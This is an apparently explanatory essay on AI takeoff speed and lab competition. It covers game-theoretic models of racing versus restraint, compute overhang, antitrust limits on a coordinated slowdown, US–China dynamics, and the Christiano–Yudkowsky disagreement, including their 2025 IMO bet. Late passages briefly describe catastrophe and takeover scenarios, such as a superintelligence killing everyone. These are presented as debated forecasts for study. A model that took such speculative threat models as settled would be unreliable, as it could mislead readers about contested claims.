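A voluntary agreement fails in Gan's model. If one laboratory cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk is still 57%. But the laboratories in the model choose a speed only once and can't punish a rival that cheats.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down their AI development at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, which is a fraction of the firms' top speed. A disaster could end both firms' profits, but only while the more capable firm is above the level that safety research has reached. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at a rate β as its rival's AI improves.

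The outcome depends on how the danger of racing compares with two quantities:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

Whether the two firms race depends on how the danger compares with two limits. The lower limit is the extra growth in profits when both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety. If the danger is below this limit, they race. The upper limit is what one firm gains by racing when its rival's speed doesn't change. If the danger is above this limit, constant racing is no longer stable, and keeping pace with safety is. Between the limits, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. A greater danger therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, provided that the firms recognize it.

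In the middle range, each firm holds back because its rival threatens to resume racing if it does. The threat is weaker if firms can hide their internal models, because a firm could then race unnoticed and build a lead that it keeps after its rival finds out. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula to the same example, with a constant level of danger whenever AI is ahead of safety. One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to multiply its profits by about 7.4 if its rival stands still.

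| Danger | Longest delay in observing a rival that still allows restraint |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

The firms in this example discount the future very heavily, so only the general pattern is informative. It suggests that keeping models internal for months could undermine an agreement that would hold if laboratories could see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators such as METR track internal research. But their analysis treats a hidden AI model as harmless until its owner deploys it, and unreleased models have already caused security incidents.

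### The case for starting early

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that many people at the company thought it would be safest for AGI to arrive soon and for takeoff to be slow. One of the reasons was "compute overhang", meaning computing power that already exists but nobody is yet using to build the most capable AI.

If AI research stopped for 20 years while the cost of computing halved every two and a half years, hardware that costs $7 trillion today would cost about $27 billion. A single company could buy it, and might jump from weak AI to superintelligence before anyone had experience with the stages in between. If developers instead use new chips as they become available, each step is smaller and people can find problems while the systems are still weak.

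Supporters add that time is worth more during takeoff than before it begins, because safety researchers can use powerful AI during takeoff and governments tend to act only after a technology has appeared. They also argued in 2023 that an agreement would be easier to reach early than late, because the few leading laboratories were all Western and mostly willing to discuss the risks.

Gan's model doesn't consider what would happen if its common rule broke down, but its equations support the worry about unused computing power. Computing power keeps doubling every six months under the rule. The length of takeoff is

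months = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50% / research share))

Suppose a laboratory follows the rule for three years and then goes back to spending half its computing power on research. It would have 833 times as much computing power for research as before and would finish takeoff in about three months, while its rivals would still need 33 months. It would also have a more than 80% chance of winning the prize. An agreement meant to produce a slow takeoff could therefore lead to a very abrupt one if a laboratory broke the agreement.

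However, this is an argument for enforcing the rule or limiting the supply of chips, not necessarily for racing. Building chips faster adds to the stock that could be used after a later breakthrough. Critics made this point in 2024, when Altman was reportedly seeking trillions of dollars for chip factories. If AGI depends mainly on an undiscovered idea, as Byrnes believes, more chips would make the jump larger whenever somebody found it.

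Laboratories also can't fully control how slow takeoff is, since much depends on the technology. Pausing now would give them more time before the dangerous stage but less time near it. If half of progress comes from better hardware, and hardware keeps improving during a six-month pause in software research, the pause delays the dangerous stage by only about three months. The pause could still be worthwhile if safety researchers used the six months well.

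The advice to start early is partly out of date. Spending has risen so much since 2023 that there is less room for a sudden jump, and Chinese laboratories are now close enough behind that an agreement among Western companies would be less useful.

### Whether laboratories may agree

Askell and her co-authors listed five things that make cooperation easier: trust, large shared gains from cooperating, small losses for a company whose rivals cheat, small gains from cheating, and large shared losses if everybody cheats. The threat of catastrophe provides the last. But a company that slows down while its rivals don't could lose customers and its lead, so a binding agreement would help.

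In July 2026, a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI, and acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

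Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued the four companies in federal court in California. They argue that the leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors and would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Fortune, 2026) adds that they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation either.

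In his essay, Amodei had asked the government to mediate talks between laboratories, or at least make them possible, which would require a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman said that safety work didn't have to wait for a waiver.

A slowdown might not hurt customers. In Gan's model, they get 45% of each laboratory's computing power during a race and about 95% under the common rule. They could use existing AI models more but would wait longer for better ones, and because Gan's model doesn't include prices, we can't tell from it which they would prefer. Gan thinks the law could treat limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

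On September 29, the chip designer Nvidia and five AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord on superintelligence. They promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, outside audits and oversight by an independent board committee. Gan points out that the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In the model, better safety work would help less than expected without such a limit. If every laboratory raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing laboratories would respond by raising research from 50% to 75%. The risk would fall only to 54%, compared with 4% if they also followed a common rule.

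### The United States and China

An American agreement would not bind Chinese laboratories. Even the 12-month delay in Gan's table is longer than their usual lag behind American companies, so those companies could lose their lead unless Chinese developers also slowed down or depended heavily on copying American models.

People who want the United States to race usually see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this view with a game in which each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They stress that only the order of these numbers matters. They reject the view because it underestimates the danger to the winner.

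Suppose that racing by either country creates a shared risk that lowers both countries' payoffs by 1.5. A country that races alone then gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get if neither raced. But if the other country is already racing, a country does better by racing too, getting 0.5 instead of −1.5. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are now both stable, as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, and each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

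Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China. Restraint would then depend on how quickly each country could detect a secret project in the other, and no outside evaluators work inside both countries' laboratories. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favor cooperation, possibly backed by carefully designed deterrence. They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but doubt that either country can be certain of that. They also argue that racing makes an opponent more likely to race.

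## Where the researchers' disagreements lie

Whether AI takeoff is sudden depends on what kind of technology developers are building as well as how hard they compete, so researchers who agree about competition can still expect very different takeoffs. Researchers disagree about how society behaves, what kind of technology AGI is, which evidence counts, and what ought to change gradually.

### Four layers of disagreement

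Christiano and Yudkowsky's disagreement about society is over whether companies and investors find the right approach early and fund it. Christiano thinks they usually do in large and valuable fields. Yudkowsky thinks they often miss it, or see it and fail to act.

The dispute about technology is whether AGI will be an enlarged version of present AI or something different in kind. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the Wright Flyer to illustrate the two views during the 2021 discussions. He suggested that in Christiano's world, AI's first flight took place in 2012 with AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom, and the field has since been slowly turning that prototype into an industry. In Yudkowsky's world, the first flight is still to come, and the systems built before it need not work even as crude versions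 of AGI.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, traced the same split to differing views of human evolution. The "catastrophists", as he called fast-takeoff proponents, think evolution was gradually improving hominid brains when "suddenly something clicked", and they expect an even sharper break with AI. Gradualists think brains merely became good enough for culture to accumulate, which made spaceships possible. They expect AI to bring faster and faster change as it takes over human work, but no sudden jump. Tallinn proposed asking how long AGI would depend on human culture. It might soon work everything out directly from physics, or it might need human knowledge and institutions for at least another decade.

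Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard even to predict each other's answers about the technology. Christiano proposed asking whether GPT-3, with five person-years of engineering, could improve itself to superintelligence. Yudkowsky couldn't tell which of them was supposed to say yes. Christiano thought it could with very little engineering, but far more slowly than humans had developed, and that in practice its computers would break before it learned to repair them. He thought the important threshold was the point where AI improves faster than the civilization around it. Yudkowsky thought five person-years would be enough for somebody with a textbook from the future, but that following the textbook would mean throwing GPT-3 away.

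The researchers disagree about whether people can learn much about AI from the history of bridges, ships and bombs. They also mean different things by "gradual". Christiano expects smooth change in the measures that people track and try to improve. Yudkowsky cares about when AI can bypass the world economy, and Kokotajlo about when people lose the power to change course. Christiano suspected that part of the disagreement was about words, because he might call progress "pretty smooth" when Yudkowsky called it "pretty lumpy".

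### Four forecasters

To see how the layers combine, suppose four forecasters agree that AGI is twenty improvements away and that companies will sell every version they build. Ana and Ben expect ten companies to compete closely, with one improvement arriving every three months and rivals copying it within another three. Cal and Dee expect a single company to have no serious rival and to make one improvement every six months.

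Ana and Cal think each of the twenty improvements adds 5% of AGI's eventual impact. Ben and Dee think the first nineteen add 10% in total and the last one adds 90%.

| Forecaster | Companies near the front | AGI arrives in | Largest single step | Time from 20% to 100% of the impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ten | 5 years | 5% | 4 years |
| Ben | Ten | 5 years | 90% | None |
| Cal | One | 10 years | 5% | 8 years |
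| Dee | One | 10 years | 90% | None |

Ana and Ben agree completely about competition, but Ben expects a jump and Ana doesn't. Cal doesn't expect a jump either, but disagrees with Ana about competition. Competition still matters to Ben because the winner in his forecast leads for only three months before its rivals catch up, while in Dee's forecast no rival is close enough to catch up.

Christiano's argument implies that these beliefs are connected. Ten companies that can choose what to work on will pick the improvements that pay soonest, so competition should make Ben's path look more like Ana's. But this holds only if building the parts in a different order would make some of them useful earlier. If nothing works until the twentieth part is in place, competition will only make the jump come sooner.

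### Whether older technologies are a guide

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, starts with the same forecast for AI as for any other technology. If about one technology in twenty has had a sudden, large impact, he gives AI a 5% chance of having one and changes that figure only when he learns something about AI that justifies it. He compared this to guessing whether a stranger, Alice, keeps a fake skeleton at home. Few people do, so a guess below 10% is sensible, but it should rise if Alice turns out to love Halloween.

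Shah saw no such detail about AI. He thought human-level intelligence was no more of a turning point than the first bridge longer than ten meters. He also argued for a starting estimate well below the 24% rate of big jumps in Sempere's list of technologies. The 24% covers jumps at any stage of a technology's history, and AI has been a field for about 60 years, so researchers may already have found the easy improvements.

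Rob Bensinger replied that the impact of past inventions has no bearing on how the next one works. In his example, an alien tells people in 1800 that new physics will let them build a bomb able to destroy a city. To judge whether the first bomb might also set the atmosphere on fire, they would need to learn the physics, and records of ship and building sizes would be almost no help. Bensinger thought AGI was similar, except that people already have an example of general intelligence in humans, who took over the world. He compared relying on past inventions to standing in a bookstore and worrying about not finding a book because most stores don't sell any.

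Bensinger also argued that even a perfectly efficient market reflects only what people have discovered, so a powerful technology could still turn out to be unexpectedly easy to build. He could understand dismissing a sudden AGI because a detailed theory of intelligence showed that current methods were the right path, but he couldn't see how the efficiency of AI research alone could lower the chance to 5%.

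Shah thought that the pattern in other fields might be evidence about AI. If discoveries in many fields very rarely have an immediate impact, there is probably a common reason, even if nobody knows what it is. People should then expect the pattern to hold for AI until they learn otherwise. Bensinger accepted the form of this argument but doubted that it was strong.

Ngo agreed that facts about AI should count for more than facts about steamships, but thought we could still learn something about people from history. He argued that if great leaps of insight are rare, researchers are more likely to reach AGI by a path that doesn't need one, and that if people usually exaggerate how different a new technology is, they may be exaggerating about AI too. Bensinger answered that neither lesson would have helped anyone in 1800 estimate the power of a nuclear bomb.

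Shulman already expected AI to speed up AI research enormously, and he objected that a huge algorithmic leap at the same time would be a "separate, additional miracle". If such a leap had a 1% chance of happening in any given year, it would have about a 2% chance of happening in a particular two-year period. The leap and the speedup aren't fully independent, though, because a leap could trigger the speedup. Shulman allowed for this and still thought that most milestones are reached without such a leap.

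To reach even odds, someone who starts at a 5% chance of a jump needs evidence that is 19 times as likely if a jump is coming as if it isn't, while someone who starts at 24% needs evidence only about three times as likely. Shah and Bensinger nearly agreed on what such evidence would be. Shah said that most of the question was whether AGI involves anything like "totally new physics", and he guessed that it doesn't, so their dispute about method depends largely on their dispute about technology.

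### How rare outstanding people are

Yudkowsky's story about Steve Jobs's missing successor was also partly about method. He said he had made the same mistake himself when he spent years writing essays on rationality, hoping to find many people who could do his kind of work. It had seemed reasonable that if one such person existed among billions, there would be others of similar ability. He judged that the attempt had largely failed. His "Sparse World Hypothesis" is that people who seem to have many near equals actually have few, because exceptional ability requires passing several thresholds at once and then continuing to build on the result.

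He thought that anyone reasoning like a gradualist would have made the same wrong prediction about people. He argued that if gradualists say their reasoning doesn't apply to that case, they may be deciding which things are gradual only after seeing how they turned out.

Christiano said that his rule was the simplest one available, which is to expect technology to behave like past technology and elections like past elections. He added that past data show people's abilities vary greatly. He asked in return what method kept Yudkowsky from being surprised every year when batteries, solar panels and microscopes improved at about the usual pace.

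That answers the charge of inconsistency, but not the question of what AGI should be compared with. Christiano compared it with the AI systems built so far. Yudkowsky thought that AGI, humans and natural selection "form an obvious set", though he admitted that the set was too small and varied to support statistics. Soares noticed that each side complained of making bad predictions when it tried to use the other's view. Yudkowsky and Bensinger made them about Steve Jobs when they applied gradualism, and Christiano and Karnofsky made them about startups when they tried to believe in secrets.

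### A map of the questions

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021), part of the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, breaks the dispute into four questions. The table gives its summary of the main positions, including scepticism that AI will transform growth.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI improve AI in an accelerating loop (an intelligence explosion)? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
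| Will capability jump around AGI even without that loop? | Yes | No | No | No |
| How fast will the economy grow afterwards? | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Ever faster, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Doubling every few weeks or months | Doubling every few years or more slowly |
| Will many comparably powerful systems exist? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

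AI capabilities can jump on the way to AGI if very few breakthroughs remain, or if the last one makes all the other parts work. The likely example is whole brain emulation (simulating a brain in detail), since a simulation that is 99% complete presumably wouldn't have 99% of the brain's ability. Capabilities could also jump just after AGI if spare computing power lets the first system run much faster or in many copies.

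The map counts three major paradigms in AI's history and perhaps ten times as many smaller breakthroughs. It defines "few" remaining breakthroughs as at most two more paradigms and nine smaller advances, and an intermediate number as three to nine paradigms and 10 to 100 advances. It treats breakthroughs as about equal in size, so the last one covers 20% of the remaining distance to AGI if five remain and 2% if 50 remain.

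Software improvements can cause an intelligence explosion only if they don't get harder to make too quickly, AI ability isn't capped just above human level, and progress is limited by intelligence rather than by some slow physical process. If an explosion happens, growth keeps accelerating until it reaches physical limits. Otherwise, growth is assumed in the map to settle at a new steady rate, estimated from the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. On that basis alone, the economy would double every few days or weeks.

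If there is a jump, one project will presumably reach it first, which nearly settles how many powerful systems there will be. Without a jump, the number depends on things like the cost of entering the race and whether projects can trade improvements. An intelligence explosion wouldn't necessarily put one project ahead, since all the projects could speed up together.

On this map, all the direct causes of a jump in AI capabilities are technical. Competition affects who ends up with powerful AI, but not whether the jump happens. Christiano's argument needs another link, in which the number of people looking for improvements affects how large each improvement is. Much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky is about whether that link exists.

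Davidson and Byrnes both expect superintelligence within about two years of AGI, but Davidson expects it to come mainly through the feedback loop and Byrnes through a jump to a new kind of AI. They would therefore watch for different warning signs.

### Why forecasts rarely settled the matter

Christiano offered to bet on almost any quantity that Yudkowsky chose. Yudkowsky expected that they would fail to agree on a bet, because each thought that his own theory fitted ordinary events. If Yudkowsky pointed to a trend, such as AI taking less and less time to go from matching people to far surpassing them, he expected Christiano to accept it and predict that it would continue, which would leave them with nothing to bet on.

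Cotra suggested choosing a collection of tests and betting on how many would show scores breaking sharply above trend within two or three years. Yudkowsky agreed in principle but doubted they could settle what counted as a break. He also expected trends on popular tests to last, because developers aim their work at those tests. He put more trust in people's sense of how intelligent a system seemed, but that is much harder to measure.

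A year of steady AI progress is weak evidence for a gradual takeoff if proponents of a fast takeoff also thought such a year likely. If a gradualist gives it a 90% chance and a fast-takeoff proponent gives it 80%, a steady year favors the gradualist by only nine to eight. Ten such years, treated as independent, would favor the gradualist by about three to one.

The events that would have shown more clearly whether Yudkowsky or Christiano was right were far off. Yudkowsky named three that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right: average programmers earning $10 million a year, a company spending $10 trillion to train one model, and world output doubling in some four-year period before the world ends. Christiano didn't expect the first at all, and expected the second only after people had already faced the main danger from AI. He was happy to bet on growth, but pointed out that Yudkowsky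 could hardly win such a bet until just before the end of the world.

### The Olympiad bet

They did find one disagreement that would be settled by 2025, over whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In this yearly contest, high school students get two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, posted in February 2022, Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem below 4%.

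Christiano and Yudkowsky bet credibility instead of money. If Christiano's probability of a gold medal was exactly 8% and Yudkowsky's exactly 16%, Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit for a gold medal, because he gave it twice the probability. Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit if there was no gold medal, because he gave that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky gave it 84%.

Christiano said beforehand that if an AI won a gold medal, he might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because the win would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limited AI more than the steady growth of models did. He might also raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. If the AI won gold without solving the hardest problem, he would update in the same direction, but less. He didn't think the bet was much evidence about progress in crowded fields, because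 few people had worked on automated proof.

Shortly before the July 2025 contest, traders on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* put the chance at 45%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. Neither solved the sixth, which was the hardest by Christiano's definition. He confirmed the result and the market paid out on yes, according to a comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

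In a comment on the market before the contest, Christiano had already partly discounted the lesson. He had first thought that gold by 2025 was out of reach, then raised his estimate within a week after looking at old problems, without seeing any new progress in AI. He thought he had overestimated how hard his own subject was, since he had once competed in the Olympiad. But he also admitted that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had thought the most likely winner was a traditional theorem prover in a year with favorable problems, but the winners were language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary English.

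Others read the result differently. In *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz thought Yudkowsky's win wasn't clear-cut, because Christiano had mostly doubted that AI would solve the hardest problem. He was more impressed by how general the methods seemed. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems AI solved were no harder than ones it could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved.

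Each side can find support in how the two companies reached gold. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that a small team had used an idea few people believed in, and that the result surprised many researchers inside the company. That sounds like the kind of secret Yudkowsky describes. But Google DeepMind got the same score at the same contest with a somewhat different approach, as one would expect in a crowded field. Its system had also scored 28 points the year before.

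Forecasters had also moved their median date for the gold medal from 2043 to 2029 in the year after July 2021, and to 2026 by July 2024. The medal came earlier than Christiano expected, but it didn't come as a surprise, so the result counts against his timing more than against his belief in gradual progress.

### Later positions

In a discussion after the 2021 exchange, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff, as defined by his own output test, at about 30%, and the chance of something like Yudkowsky's more extreme version at 10% to 20%. He wasn't confident in these numbers. He gave similar odds to several other strange futures, including one in which AI progress never takes off.

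Yudkowsky still expects disaster. In a 2025 book, he and Soares argued that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they called for an international agreement to stop anyone from building one. Their conclusion doesn't depend on there being a secret route to AGI.

Since *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo has changed his forecast dates more than his view of how takeoff works. He still expects automated research to drive the acceleration.

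Researchers who agree about takeoff speed can still disagree about the danger. Christiano said in 2021 that the risk of building AI with the wrong goals had almost nothing to do with takeoff speed, although a fast takeoff would make early preparation more valuable. Shulman shared most of Christiano's expectations about gradual progress but, according to Cotra, thought a catastrophe was more likely.
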